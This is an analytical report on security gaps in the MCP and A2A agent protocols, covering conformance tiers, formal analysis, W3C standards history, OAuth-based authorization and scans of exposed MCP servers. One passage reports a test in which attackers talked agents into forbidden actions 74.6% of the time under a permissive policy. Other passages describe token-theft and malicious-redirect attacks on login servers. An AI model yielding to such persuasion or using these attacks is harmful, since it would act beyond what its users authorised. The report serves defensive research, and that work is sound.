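Anyone may run the Model Context Protocol (MCP) conformance test suite on any client or server, but only the project's official SDKs get a rating. MCP's *SDK Tiers* requires an SDK to pass every applicable required test for Tier 1 and 80% of them for Tier 2, and sets no minimum for Tier 3. The tiers have other conditions too, such as a seven-day deadline for Tier 1 maintainers to fix critical bugs. If tests fail continuously for four weeks, the project's SDK Working Group may move the SDK down a tier.

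The server score reveals little about authorization, as the official PHP kit shows. In an August 2026 audit, summarized in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)*, the kit passed all 67 server tests but only 10 of 50 client tests, and 38 of its 40 client failures concerned authorization. It was kept out of Tier 2 by its weak client score and because its maintainers had never released a stable version 1.0. The tiers do put some pressure on maintainers to fix authorization, because the same document ranks that as the first step toward Tier 2.

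A company that builds its file server with a Tier 1 SDK does not have to run the suite on the finished product, and it can leave authorization off without affecting the SDK's rating. The suite's design takes this division between SDK and product into account. It omits a recommendation about naming all the scopes an operation needs, partly because a test would examine the example application's settings and not the SDK.

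Independent developers can publish their test results, but they don't get a certification mark for them. In September 2026, attesto_mcp_server's *Conformance evidence* reported that the server had passed all 37 scored scenarios for the July version of MCP. It described this as reproducible evidence, "not a certification". Nine other scenarios failed without affecting the score, because they tested an optional extension that the server doesn't offer.

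Extensions don't count toward the SDK tiers either. If mandatory scopes or signed tools started as an extension, as new MCP features now usually do, an SDK could omit them and keep its Tier 1 rating. The AI program for Kubernetes handles new requirements better, because its SHOULDs are on a path to becoming MUSTs.

### AgentRFC: a broken rule or no rule

A conformance suite can't fail a product for lacking something the specification never required. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, March 2026) looked for both requirements missing from specifications and implementations that don't meet the existing ones. It covered five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Negotiation Protocol, and two unrelated protocols that share the initials ACP.

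They began by copying every statement in a specification that affects safety or behavior, along with its strength (MUST, SHOULD, MAY or not specified). They found 37 such statements in MCP's documents. For each action, they recorded who takes it, what triggers it and what it changes. They also separated what the protocol allows from ordinary accidents, such as an expired token, and from what an attacker might do. They then used these records to build a model in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system can move from one state to another.

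A program called a model checker then explored every state the small model could reach, looking for one that broke a security principle. When it found one, it produced the sequence of steps that led there. Zheng and Zhang turned these sequences into tests they could run on real software.

Their 11 principles include all three of the safety features that concern the bank. For scopes, whatever agent A delegates to agent B must be a subset of A's own permissions:

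delegation[A][B] ⊆ original_caps[A]

An agent that may only read files therefore can't authorize another to delete them. For provenance, a tool's description must carry cryptographic proof of who published it. For audit logs, the number of log entries must never fall below the number of messages:

audit_count ≥ msg_count

This last condition is easy to check but too weak to define a useful log, since a server could satisfy it with blank entries.

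The other principles cover agents' identities, protection against injected instructions, user consent, safe behavior after errors, and revoking credentials when a session closes. Three more concern completeness: well-defined messages, a full account of how sessions start and end, and security that still holds when someone connects two protocols.

The resulting grid of five protocols by 11 principles showed 33 violations. The paper elsewhere counts only seven checked principles for one of the ACP protocols, so the failure rate is not 33 in 55. Zheng and Zhang then ran 42 tests on reference SDKs for two protocols and on official reference servers. They report that the tests confirmed violations in working software, but they withheld the individual findings while they notified the maintainers.

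Zheng and Zhang distinguish broken requirements from unfollowed recommendations and missing rules. They cite MCP's rule that servers MUST sanitize tool outputs, meaning remove harmful content from them, and class the reference SDK's failure to do so as a broken rule. MCP only recommended logging (a SHOULD), so its absence is a weakness but not a breach. MCP had no rule on signing tool descriptions, and A2A had no rule limiting delegation. None of the protocols required a comprehensive audit trail.

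The bank's engineer should report a broken rule as a bug, which a conformance test might have caught. A missing rule requires a new proposal, which delays the fix. The paper doesn't sort the 33 violations into these two categories, so the total doesn't show whether agent protocols suffer more from poor compliance or from weak requirements.

The example of a broken rule is open to dispute, because the duty to sanitize outputs falls on servers, and an SDK's maintainers could reply that only a server's author knows which outputs are harmful. The paper also lists refusing unauthorized requests as an MCP requirement, but the requirement applies only to servers that have adopted the optional authorization rules.

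The results are preliminary. The models were small, with two or three agents and two permissions, and people had to interpret the specifications before any program could check them. The version of MCP in the paper's reference list dates from November 2024, though the text also discusses later authorization rules. The July 2026 revision has since tightened the client's side of authorization. It also removed protocol-level sessions, so the complaint that MCP doesn't revoke credentials when a session closes no longer applies. A new analysis would instead have to cover when a credential should expire.

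## Protections that implementers did not want: the W3C record

The companies that would have to build a protection often help decide whether a specification requires it. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes standards for web pages and browsers, they do so as paying members. Members have included browser makers, advertising groups, film studios, and civil liberties organizations such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

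### How W3C decides

Working groups write W3C's standards. They seek consensus, invite public comments and consider experience with real products, and then the full membership has to approve the result (W3C, 2023). An older draft of W3C's rules defines consensus as substantial support with no Formal Objection.

When someone files a Formal Objection, W3C tries to find a solution that nobody objects to. If that fails, a panel called the W3C Council now rules on the objection. During the disputes described here, the Director, Tim Berners-Lee, made these rulings, and W3C's members could appeal them. As Daniel Glazman pointed out to Jaffe (2019), then W3C's chief executive, only individuals could file objections, so a privacy group that disliked a standard had to act through one of its members.

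W3C also has horizontal review, in which specialists in areas such as privacy, security and accessibility check drafts from every working group. W3C's *WG New Spec* (2026) records a related review in which its architecture group examined a privacy signal called Global Privacy Control. The reviewers found that the draft didn't explain how the signal should work in background scripts that serve several pages at once, and the editors decided to remove it from one kind of script. The reviewers also worried that the design followed US law too closely, and marked it "satisfied, but with concerns". This kind of review can catch mistakes in a protection, but it doesn't give websites a reason to adopt it.

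### Do Not Track

When someone reads about an illness on one site and books a flight on another, a company with ads on both pages can recognize the browser and add the two visits to one profile. Do Not Track (DNT) was meant to let people object to this. When someone turned it on, their browser added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent.

W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group took up the idea in 2011 and split it into two documents. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines the signal and the replies a site can give, such as "N" for no tracking. The only duty it places on a site concerns how the site reports its behavior. Roy Fielding, who later opposed compulsory encryption in HTTP/2, was one of its editors.

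The duties were in the second document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019). The site a person meant to visit could keep collecting data and personalizing its pages, but it could not pass the data to companies that the document barred from collecting it. An outside ad company could not link the person's visits across sites unless the person agreed. It could still collect what it needed for security, debugging, billing, and limiting how often someone saw the same ad. These were conditional requirements, because they applied only to companies that claimed to follow the document.

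The advertising industry wanted a much larger exception. In 2012 Rachel Thomas of the Direct Marketing Association asked the group to permit marketing itself, arguing that people can ignore an offer and so suffer no harm. Fielding replied that targeted marketing was exactly what people were trying to turn off, according to Out-Law News (2012).

Microsoft made the dispute worse by turning DNT on in the recommended settings for Internet Explorer 10. IAPP (2012) reported that users would get a prominent notice and could change the setting. Microsoft cited its own survey, in which 75% of PC users wanted DNT on. The Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of ad industry groups with its own privacy code, announced that it would not penalize members for ignoring the browser's signal, because Microsoft, not the user, had made the choice.

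Fielding, who helped develop Apache, agreed with the advertisers on this point. Apache then ran about 60% of websites, and he wrote a patch that made it ignore DNT signals from Internet Explorer 10 (The Register, *Apache man disables Internet Explorer 10 privacy setting*, 2012).

The final text adopted Fielding's position. A general-purpose browser MUST leave the preference unset until the user chooses, so a secure default would have broken the standard. Fielding and Singer argue that DNT does nothing by itself, and that sites will respect it only if they believe someone chose it deliberately. This is reasonable for a voluntary signal, but most people never change their settings, so the rule also kept down the number of people who objected to tracking, which suited the advertisers. Microsoft (2015) gave in and dropped the default, explaining that sites could otherwise use it as a reason to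 ignore the signal.

By then the advertisers had left. In July 2013 the group rejected a DAA proposal to limit how long companies could keep the exact web addresses people visited, but let them keep recording general interests, such as "interested in travel" (Perkins Coie, 2013). Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher who had helped propose DNT, resigned that month because he saw no path to consensus. Mastria (2013) announced the DAA's withdrawal in September, complaining that the group had not even defined tracking after two years and that W3C was built to settle technical questions, not public policy. Mastria also accused Peter Swire, a former co-chair, of abandoning W3C's procedure. In a reply preserved in an email from Jaffe, Swire called this "the most convenient excuse".

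The group eventually defined tracking, but the companies whose behavior the definition was supposed to change had already left, and nothing obliged them to follow it. W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018) reports that all the major browsers could send the signal by then. According to Olejnik, some sites, including Twitter, honored it at first but later stopped. W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 for lack of adoption (notice sent by Jia, 2019).

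Even the wording of the closing statement caused disagreement. A draft blamed W3C members who would not implement the standard, but Seltzer, W3C's strategy lead, corrected this in an email, writing that too few sites had been willing to. The correction seems right. Browser makers had built their part, which cost little, but the missing part would have cost ad companies money.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

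In April 2020, researchers, browser makers, EFF and two newspapers proposed Global Privacy Control (GPC) to W3C. The browser again adds one line to each request, this time asking the site not to sell or share the person's information. According to PPC Land, California's requirement took effect in January 2021, and Colorado recognized GPC under its own law from July 2024. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle California's accusation that it ignored such opt-outs (http.dev).

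| | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|
| What the user asks | Do not track me across sites | Do not sell or share my information |
| What a site has to do | Nothing, unless it promised to comply | Honor the request, in California and some other states |
| Risk in ignoring it | Little, unless the site had promised | Investigation and penalties |
| Browser support | All major browsers by 2018 | Brave, DuckDuckGo and Firefox first; Edge, Safari and Chrome only as a legal deadline approached |
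| Position at W3C | Abandoned in 2019 | Working Draft in April 2026 |

By August 2026, more than 385,000 websites had declared support for GPC. Amazon received about 349.5 million opt-out requests in 2025 from people who did not want their activity used for ads on other sites, and it attributes most of them to visits with GPC turned on. The GPC proposers gave both figures to W3C's reviewers. But a declaration doesn't prove that a site stopped selling data, and Amazon counted requests, not people.

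A legal duty doesn't guarantee that a site complies, either. California accused Sephora of ignoring the GPC signal after the duty took effect, and the proposers' submission to W3C cites a joint investigative sweep by California, Colorado and Connecticut. These actions don't show how many sites still ignore GPC.

The two signals work in almost the same way and only GPC had a law behind it, but other differences keep the comparison from being a clean natural experiment. Zucker-Scharff, Brookman and Zimmeck, who edited the GPC draft, designed it to match California's rules, so we can't separate the effect of the law from that of the design. GPC is also a more limited request than DNT was. And California's lawmakers had already decided what counted as selling data, so the W3C group didn't have to repeat the argument that had exhausted the group before it.

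Timing also matters, because California already required many businesses to accept opt-outs when GPC arrived, so they had some of the necessary systems and staff. DNT asked companies to build these voluntarily. But EDRi expected that the US Federal Trade Commission could fine companies that promised to honor DNT and then didn't, which gave cautious companies a reason not to make that promise.

The history of browser support is better evidence because it includes decisions about the same signal under different laws. Until recently, California required websites to honor GPC but did not require browsers to offer it. By January 2023, a volunteer's attempt to add GPC to Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome and Edge, had lapsed for lack of time. An engineer noted in Chromium's *Proposal of web facing feature about Sec-GPC implementation* that Chrome was "still undecided" about the feature.

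California then enacted the Opt Me Out Act in October 2025. From 1 January 2027, browsers must offer a setting that sends an opt-out signal, and the setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure", according to Orrick's *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation* (2025). The law doesn't require the setting to be on by default. It also protects browser makers from liability if a site ignores the signal, as IAPP explains, which makes the duty easier for them to accept.

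*Intent to Prototype* (Czarnecki) gave the new law as the reason for building GPC into Chromium. Edge began rolling it out in October 2026 (Marteklas, 2026, *Lepiej późno niż wcale*). Apple put it in a test version of Safari soon afterwards, though *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control* (Heer, 2026) noted that the checkbox was buried in the Advanced tab.

Google's delay is easy to explain because it earns most of its money from advertising. Apple's delay is harder to explain, because it advertises Safari's privacy features and still waited until the deadline was close. Brave and DuckDuckGo went further than the law requires by turning GPC on by default, but privacy is their main selling point.

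The effect of a state law can also stop at the state's border. Cubbins (2026), in *Chrome's GPC privacy toggle will seemingly only show up where required*, reported that Chrome would probably show the setting only where the law requires it. The Markup's *Why a new California law could change the way all Americans browse* (2025) had raised the hope that browser makers would give it to everyone. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026), California's privacy agency, proposed rules that name GPC and would require businesses to honor an opt-out before they load trackers that sell or share data.

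### Encrypted Media Extensions

The next dispute, over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), was about a promise not to sue, whereas DNT had been about companies giving up data. EME lets a web page play video protected by digital rights management (DRM), software that controls how people can use what they have paid for. The page passes encrypted video to a separate module in the browser, which obtains a key and decrypts it. Film studios and Netflix wanted a standard way to do this without plug-ins.

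Laws in the United States and many other countries can make it illegal to bypass DRM even for a purpose that doesn't infringe copyright. A researcher who takes apart a decryption module to look for security flaws therefore risks a lawsuit. EFF had opposed EME from the start, but offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised to use these laws only alongside another legal claim, such as copyright infringement. Studios could still have sued pirates, but not people who merely examined the module or adapted a video for disabled viewers.

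W3C already asked companies that help write a standard for a different legal promise, and they generally agree to let everyone use their relevant patents without payment. Most implementers gain from that promise because it protects them from each other, whereas EFF's covenant would mainly have protected outsiders.

Berners-Lee argued that people would watch encrypted video anyway, and that watching it in a browser was safer than downloading an app, according to MacSurfer's *EFF resigns from W3C in wake of EME DRM standardisation*. W3C also expected EME to improve accessibility. EFF replied, in a letter quoted in LWN's *EME is now a W3C recommendation*, that browsers would now contain code that billions of people used but researchers could not lawfully audit. The Ethereum Foundation (2017) had filed its own Formal Objection that April, arguing that EME conflicted with W3C's mission.

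Both sides could be right about security. A browser may well be a safer place for DRM than a separate app, and the same DRM would be safer still if researchers could examine it. The two sides really disagreed about W3C's bargaining power. W3C's leaders doubted that DRM's supporters would accept a compromise, and the major browsers already supported EME, so refusing to publish it would not have removed it. EFF thought W3C's approval was valuable enough that W3C could attach conditions to it.

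On 6 July 2017 Berners-Lee overruled the objections. EFF appealed, complaining that W3C had never asked the members to vote on the covenant. Cory Doctorow of EFF, quoted in *EFF Resigns From W3C* (2017), called the appeal the first in W3C's history. In the vote that followed, 108 of the 185 participating members (58.4%) supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained (Techdirt, *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved*, 2017). W3C published the standard on 18 September, and EFF resigned the same day.

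The vote was on whether to publish EME without the covenant, so it doesn't show how many members would have signed one. Some of the 108 may have been willing to, but they could have the feature they wanted without giving anything up.

### Secure contexts

Browser makers took the opposite view when a protection helped them. In the early 2010s, a web page could ask for access to a person's location or camera even if it had loaded over an unencrypted connection. Someone controlling a café's Wi-Fi could alter the page before it reached the browser and use any permission the visitor had given the real site.

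Chromium's *Prefer Secure Origins For Powerful New Features* compares the web with phones. Android and iOS require developers to sign their apps, so a user who lets one app use the camera isn't also giving access to someone else's code. On the web, that check had been optional. An MCP permission has the same weakness if nobody has verified which server will use it.

A Google engineer edited W3C's first draft of a solution, *Requirements for Powerful Features* (2014). The idea became known as secure contexts. The browser checks whether a page arrived over HTTPS or from another trusted source, such as the user's own machine. If it did not, the page's code cannot use the restricted features, but the rest of the page still works.

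This was easiest for new features, because no site depended on them yet. Existing features took longer. Chromium's *Deprecating Powerful Features on Insecure Origins* acknowledged that millions of sites still did not support HTTPS. Chrome restricted features one at a time, and stopped giving unencrypted pages a user's location in 2016. Apple's browser engine had an open request for secure contexts by May of that year (Fulgham, 2016, *Implement W3C Secure Contexts Draft Specification*), and the first code followed a year later.

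In January 2018 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that all new features visible to websites would require a secure context. The announcement, *Secure Contexts Everywhere*, allowed exceptions, such as a new color name for web designers. Mozilla also told its staff to push for the same rule in standards work.

Browser makers had good reasons to agree. Users blame the browser when a stranger turns on their camera, and a permission prompt is of little use if the request may not come from the site it names. Much of the work fell to site owners, who had to obtain certificates and move their pages to HTTPS. If they refused, their sites would lose the features, the same kind of pressure browser makers had used with HTTP/2. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, also helped because it had begun issuing certificates for free.

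None of this depended on a finished standard. W3C's *Secure Contexts* (2023) was still a Candidate Recommendation Draft nine years after the first version. Do Not Track (DNT) also reached the candidate stage but had very little effect.

MCP clients could copy the method. A client could let any remote server offer tools that read public data, but hide tools that change or delete files unless the server requires authorization. A company that wanted its deletion tool to work would then have to require authorization. However, the client would be relying on the server's tool annotations, which a dishonest operator can falsify.

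### Who gains, and who can refuse

These cases suggest that a protection survives when the people who must build it gain from it, or when they cannot refuse. Ad companies would have lost data by honoring DNT and could ignore it. DRM's supporters gained nothing from EFF's covenant and could get their standard without it. Browser makers benefited from secure contexts, and site owners could not get the restricted features without them. Most websites gain little from GPC, but some now face a penalty for ignoring it.

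This rule is easy to abuse, because after a protection has succeeded we can nearly always find somebody who gained. The rule is useful only if we work out the gains and penalties beforehand. "Cannot refuse" also covers very different situations. A page without HTTPS can't use a restricted feature at all, whereas a site that ignores GPC keeps working until a regulator notices, and its owner may gamble that none will.

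Google's Privacy Sandbox is the hardest case to fit into this pattern. Google built this set of tools for Chrome and Android to support advertising with less tracking. One of them, Topics, had the browser work out a few of a person's interests and share them with advertisers, who then had less need to follow the person from site to site. Google controlled the most popular browser and wanted to keep its advertising business, so it had strong reasons to make the tools succeed. Yet by October 2025 it had scheduled Topics and several of the other tools for phaseout.

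Part of the answer is that Google needed advertisers and publishers to rebuild their systems around the new tools, but they could keep using the old tracking cookies because Google had dropped its plan to block them in Chrome. The condition therefore has to hold for everyone who must cooperate for the protection to work. It is also debatable whether Privacy Sandbox was a protection in the same sense as the others, since its purpose was to keep targeted advertising going.

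Do Not Track (DNT) failed on the receiving side, even though browsers were willing to send the signal. Signed MCP tools could fail in the same way if server authors saw no reason to sign.

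## Authorization scopes in MCP and A2A

An authorization scope in MCP depends on three programs: the client, the MCP server, and the authorization server, which is the login server that issues tokens. Three different companies may run them. If the MCP server doesn't require a token, the scope has no effect, even if the other two programs follow the specification.

### From "files:read" to "files:write"

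Take the assistant that an employee has asked to delete three files, and suppose it lists the contents of the shared drive first. The company has chosen to adopt authorization. The Model Context Protocol text of July 2026 then calls for roughly these steps:

1. The client asks for the file list without a token. The server MUST refuse with status code 401, which tells the client to get one, and SHOULD name the scope it needs, here "files:read".
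2. The server MUST publish a short document that names its login server, and the client MUST use it. The login server MUST describe its own addresses and features in at least one of two standard formats, and the client MUST support both.
3. The client MUST have an identifier for use with the login server. Both SHOULD support identifiers that are web addresses, where the client's developer publishes its details. They MAY also support dynamic client registration, in which the client signs itself up automatically, though the July version deprecates this.
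4. The client SHOULD request only the scopes it needs, and MUST state which MCP server the token is for. It MUST also make up a one-time secret and send the login server a scrambled version of it, a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange).
5. The employee logs in and gives consent in a browser. The login server sends back a temporary code, and SHOULD add its own address so that the client can tell who is answering. The client MUST check the address if it is there. If it is missing, the client MUST reject the reply only where the login server had promised to include it.
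6. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, which a thief who had copied only the code could not do. The client MUST send the token with every request, and the MCP server MUST check that the login server issued it for this MCP server and no other. The assistant gets its list.
7. The client asks the server to delete the files. Its token covers only "files:read", so the server SHOULD answer with status code 403 and name the missing scope, "files:write".
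8. A client acting for a person SHOULD go back to the login server for a token with the extra scope, which may mean asking the employee again. A client acting on its own account MAY give up instead.

Because authorization as a whole is OPTIONAL, every MUST in the list applies only to implementations that support it. Most of them protect the token from theft or misuse. The rules on scopes, which limit what the token allows, are weaker. OAuth 2.1, the login framework that MCP builds on, requires a server to check that a token has the right scope, but MCP lets each server decide which scopes exist and which tools need them. A company could define one scope that covers everything on the drive and still comply fully.

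In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client SHOULD request every scope a server lists if the server doesn't name the one it needs. According to the November 2025 text, a general-purpose client usually knows too little about a service to choose, so the login server and the user decide at the consent stage. This reduces interruptions, but the user has to judge permissions that the client's developers couldn't. Under the July 2026 text, the list should contain only the minimum scopes for basic use, which helps if server authors follow it.

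Scopes also accumulate, because when the assistant goes back for "files:write", it requests its earlier scopes again to keep the permissions it needs for other work. The procedure doesn't revoke the write permission once the three files are gone. Login servers SHOULD issue short-lived tokens, which limits the damage if someone steals one, but the client may also hold a refresh token that it can use to get new ones.

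Even a well-chosen scope only names a kind of action. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) proposes also checking each tool call against written limits before it runs, such as a maximum payment of $5,000. For the shared drive, the limit might be three deletions per request. In Uchibeke's test, attackers who tried to talk an agent into forbidden actions succeeded 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy and in none of 879 attempts under a restrictive one. This shows that persuading the model did not get anyone past the restrictive check, although a policy that blocks what attackers want will stop them, and Uchibeke's company develops the system.

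Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that tying a token to one server works only when the login server supports it. Even without that support, the client must name its target, and the MCP server must reject any token that it can't confirm was meant for it. But many companies already have a login server, bought for other purposes, and the MCP project can't make its vendor add the feature.

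### Five versions and one donation

| Version | Status of authorization | Main change to authorization | Project's home |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No framework | None | Anthropic |
| March 2025 | OPTIONAL | Adopted OAuth 2.1 | Anthropic |
| June 2025 | OPTIONAL | Separated MCP servers from login servers; clients must name the server a token is for | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | OPTIONAL | Let servers ask for further scopes during use; preferred web addresses as client identifiers | Anthropic |
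| July 2026 | OPTIONAL | Clients must check which login server answered; deprecated dynamic registration | AAIF |

Model Context Protocol (2025) described the March 2025 addition as a "comprehensive authorization framework". It also required a lot of work from developers. In that version's worked example, the MCP server issued its own tokens, although a developer could use a separate login server. If the login server didn't offer dynamic registration, the client's developer had to build in an identifier for that server or ask users to obtain one and type it in.

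The June version corrected the first problem. According to Parecki (2025), an editor of OAuth 2.1 who followed the work closely, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or log users in. The same release required clients to specify which server each token was for, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens (Model Context Protocol, 2025). So the maintainers added a protection while reducing the work for server authors, the people most likely to object to a new requirement.

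The November 2025 version appeared two weeks before Anthropic donated MCP to the AAIF. It already contained the request for "files:write", the rule tying tokens to one server, and the requirement that clients use PKCE. Tabata (2026) acknowledges in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, on the AAIF's own blog, that the main building blocks came from earlier versions and that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

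Model Context Protocol (2026) announced those changes as six proposals for "authorization hardening". Two are clearly protections: the check on which login server answered, and the requirement that clients keep credentials from different login servers separate. The other four mostly make logins more reliable or clarify existing rules. For instance, clients must now declare whether they are desktop programs or websites, because some login servers had treated desktop programs as websites and rejected their local return addresses.

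The check on login servers addresses a problem that MCP makes more common, because one client often deals with many servers. An attacker who controls one login server can try to trick the client into sending it a code or token issued by an honest one. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists this check and the new credential rule under "minor changes". That seems a fair description of the work involved, though the maintainers made the check a MUST when they could have left it as advice.

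On this evidence, the donation did not change how the maintainers handled authorization. Both before and after it, they tightened the rules for companies that had adopted authorization but did not require others to adopt it. The sentence making authorization OPTIONAL has stayed the same since March 2025. We would expect this continuity because the transfer kept the same people in charge of the specification.

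One release isn't enough evidence to rule out a slower effect, and we can't know what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the project. New rules also take time to reach products. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) reported in January that developers had implemented the June 2025 version more widely than the November one.

### What happened to OAuth

MCP inherited its authorization rules from OAuth, a framework with its own long dispute over how loose it is. OAuth lets a person give one application limited access to their account on another without sharing a password. In July 2012, OAuth 2.0's lead author, Eran Hammer, announced that he had resigned and taken his name off the specification after three years of work.

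In a blog post called *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell*, Hammer blamed a compromise between web companies and makers of business software. The two sides had settled many disagreements by making things optional or leaving them for later, which turned OAuth from a protocol into a framework for building one. Hammer thought an expert could use it securely but most developers would not.

The IETF published OAuth 2.0 that October, and it became the usual way to connect accounts across the web. Fixes came separately, including PKCE in 2015, which was originally for phone apps because they can't keep a permanent secret. In January 2025 the IETF collected the lessons in RFC 9700, a Best Current Practice. It requires login servers to compare return addresses exactly, with a narrow exception for local apps, and forbids the old method of having users type their passwords into the application. It also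 requires clients that use several login servers to guard against confusing them. MCP spelled out this requirement for its own clients in July 2026.

OAuth 2.1 puts the stricter rules into the main document. It was still a draft when MCP's July 2026 version cited it, about fourteen years after Hammer left.

This history partly supports both sides of the argument. A loose framework spread widely, and the people responsible for it later tightened it, much as Thaler and Aboba would have predicted. But that didn't fix what developers had already built. Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 OAuth login providers in a 2022 study and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP avoided some of this by starting from OAuth 2.1, so it never offered the password method. The problem Hammer described remains, because a developer can still build a working login without following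 the parts of the framework that make it safe.

### Two scans of live servers

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched two databases of machines on the public internet and found 28,715 possible MCP server addresses. The team sent each one an MCP greeting, and 7,973 replied like MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found that 99 were genuine.

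Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools with no authentication. Another 2,312 (29%) used a static token or API key, a fixed string that works like a shared password. The remaining 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The official text made OAuth OPTIONAL, but Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory for remote servers since March 2025. If it were mandatory, most of these servers would be in breach.

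A second study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), seems to show a much worse situation. Padilla ran four scans in July 2026, using eleven sources, including software directories and internet-wide scans. The scans confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them in depth, and 380 of those (91.8%) lacked OAuth.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.55%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |
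| No credential of any kind | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 in one scan (22.8%) |
| Servers that turned strangers away at the first greeting | Counted | Left out of the tests |

The headline figures, 40.55% and 91.8%, measure different things. Padilla's 91.8% counts all servers without OAuth, including those that require a key, so the comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose the servers. The detailed tests excluded servers that required credentials on first contact, and servers with OAuth are the most likely to do that. Padilla later calls the 91.8% "unauthenticated", but the measurement shows only that those servers lacked OAuth.

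Padilla's figure is lower on the stricter measure of whether tools can be used without a credential, even though the sample favored open servers. This may be because Padilla counted servers that allowed a tool call without a credential, while Zhou and colleagues sorted servers mainly by their response to the greeting. Some servers may respond to any greeting but require a key later. The different sources and dates could also explain the gap.

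Neither percentage describes MCP servers in general. Both studies missed servers on private company networks, which may well have better protection, or none because their owners trust the network. Zhou and colleagues also removed duplicates only by address and port, so a company running fifty copies of one server could be counted fifty times. Many of the servers are also short-lived, and of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 were gone three days later.

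### Flaws behind the login

Zhou and colleagues then tested 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. They started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, because registering by hand with each server would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and others that failed to connect or didn't complete a normal login.

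The servers that the team couldn't enter may be better run than the ones it could, so the findings don't show that all OAuth servers are flawed. The most common flaw, found on 114 servers, let anyone register a client and have the login server send its codes to any address, including an attacker's. This flaw is also possible only on servers with dynamic registration, the feature that got them into the sample. The paper reports 325 flaws, though its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

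A high failure rate is also normal for OAuth. The 97 of 100 providers that failed the 2022 test were mostly established web services unrelated to MCP. MCP servers did look worse on PKCE. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of the 119 servers (68%) let a client omit PKCE or use a weak form of it, compared with 43% of the providers that supported PKCE in the earlier study.

Some of the flaws break existing rules, while others result from a missing rule. OAuth 2.1 generally requires login servers to enforce PKCE, so most of those 81 servers probably broke a MUST that applied to them because they had adopted authorization. The 28 servers that didn't properly compare return addresses broke another. But a login server that lets a stranger register a malicious return address still follows the matching rule if it checks that the address used matches the registered one. Zhou and colleagues want the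 specification to restrict which addresses a client may register. The July 2026 version instead deprecated dynamic registration, so the problem will remain until servers stop offering it.

A flawed login is still safer than no login. To exploit most of these flaws, an attacker has to get a particular person to follow a link and often to approve a request, whereas anyone who finds the address of an open server can get in. One of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined held more than 5,000 customer records, with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. Its owner had meant it for internal use and left out authentication by mistake.

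### The missing user in A2A

A2A has a harder authorization problem, because an agent that accepts a task may pass part of it to another agent, which may pass it on again. Each agent publishes a description of itself, including how callers must log in, for example with OAuth, an API key or a certificate. According to Uchibeke, A2A's guide for companies requires agents to enforce "appropriate authorization" before sensitive actions, but doesn't specify how.

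In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found 11 weaknesses in A2A's first stable version. They assumed that all parties followed every MUST and SHOULD and turned on every optional protection, including signed agent descriptions, so these are faults in the specification rather than in its implementation.

A2A does not require a delegated task to carry the identity of the person who started it, and has no standard field for that identity. Suppose the employee's assistant sends a task to a records agent, which passes it to an archive agent at another company. The archive agent can identify the records agent as the caller, but it has no standard way to trace the request to the employee, so it can't check whether the employee was allowed to make it.

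The gap matters most when the archive agent needs an extra permission. It reports this to the records agent, which tells the assistant, which asks the employee. The message has no field for the agent that needs the permission or for the chain of agents that relayed the request, so the employee has to decide without knowing which agent will use the permission.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the original user and each agent along the way, with a MUST-level requirement that any request for extra permission carry that information. They also propose that the credentials the user then grants work only for the agent that needs them. They modeled the problem in TLA+, the language that Zheng and Zhang used for *AgentRFC*. The model reached a state that violated the security property under A2A's current rules, but did not reach one when the new token was added.

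Some of the other gaps are simpler. A2A ties each task to the client that started it but has no such rule for conversations. It also sets no time limit on paused tasks. Agents describe their own skills, and a signature on the description shows who published it but not whether the claims are true.

Companies can add their own identity tokens to A2A, but these work only if every agent in the chain understands them, and the agents may belong to companies that have never dealt with each other. A shared protocol should solve this kind of problem, though A2A's designers may have deliberately left identity to the connection between each pair of agents. Lotfi and colleagues treat vaguely leaving something to implementers as a weakness, so they count more weaknesses than A2A's maintainers might. Privacy is a better objection to passing identity along the chain, because a token that names the employee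 tells every company who is asking, and some of them may not need to know.

MCP better handles the one extra step of a server connecting to another service. An MCP server MUST NOT pass the client's token on to that service and has to get a separate one. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected to an outside service this way, usually by sending the user through a second login. The outside service can then identify the user's account.

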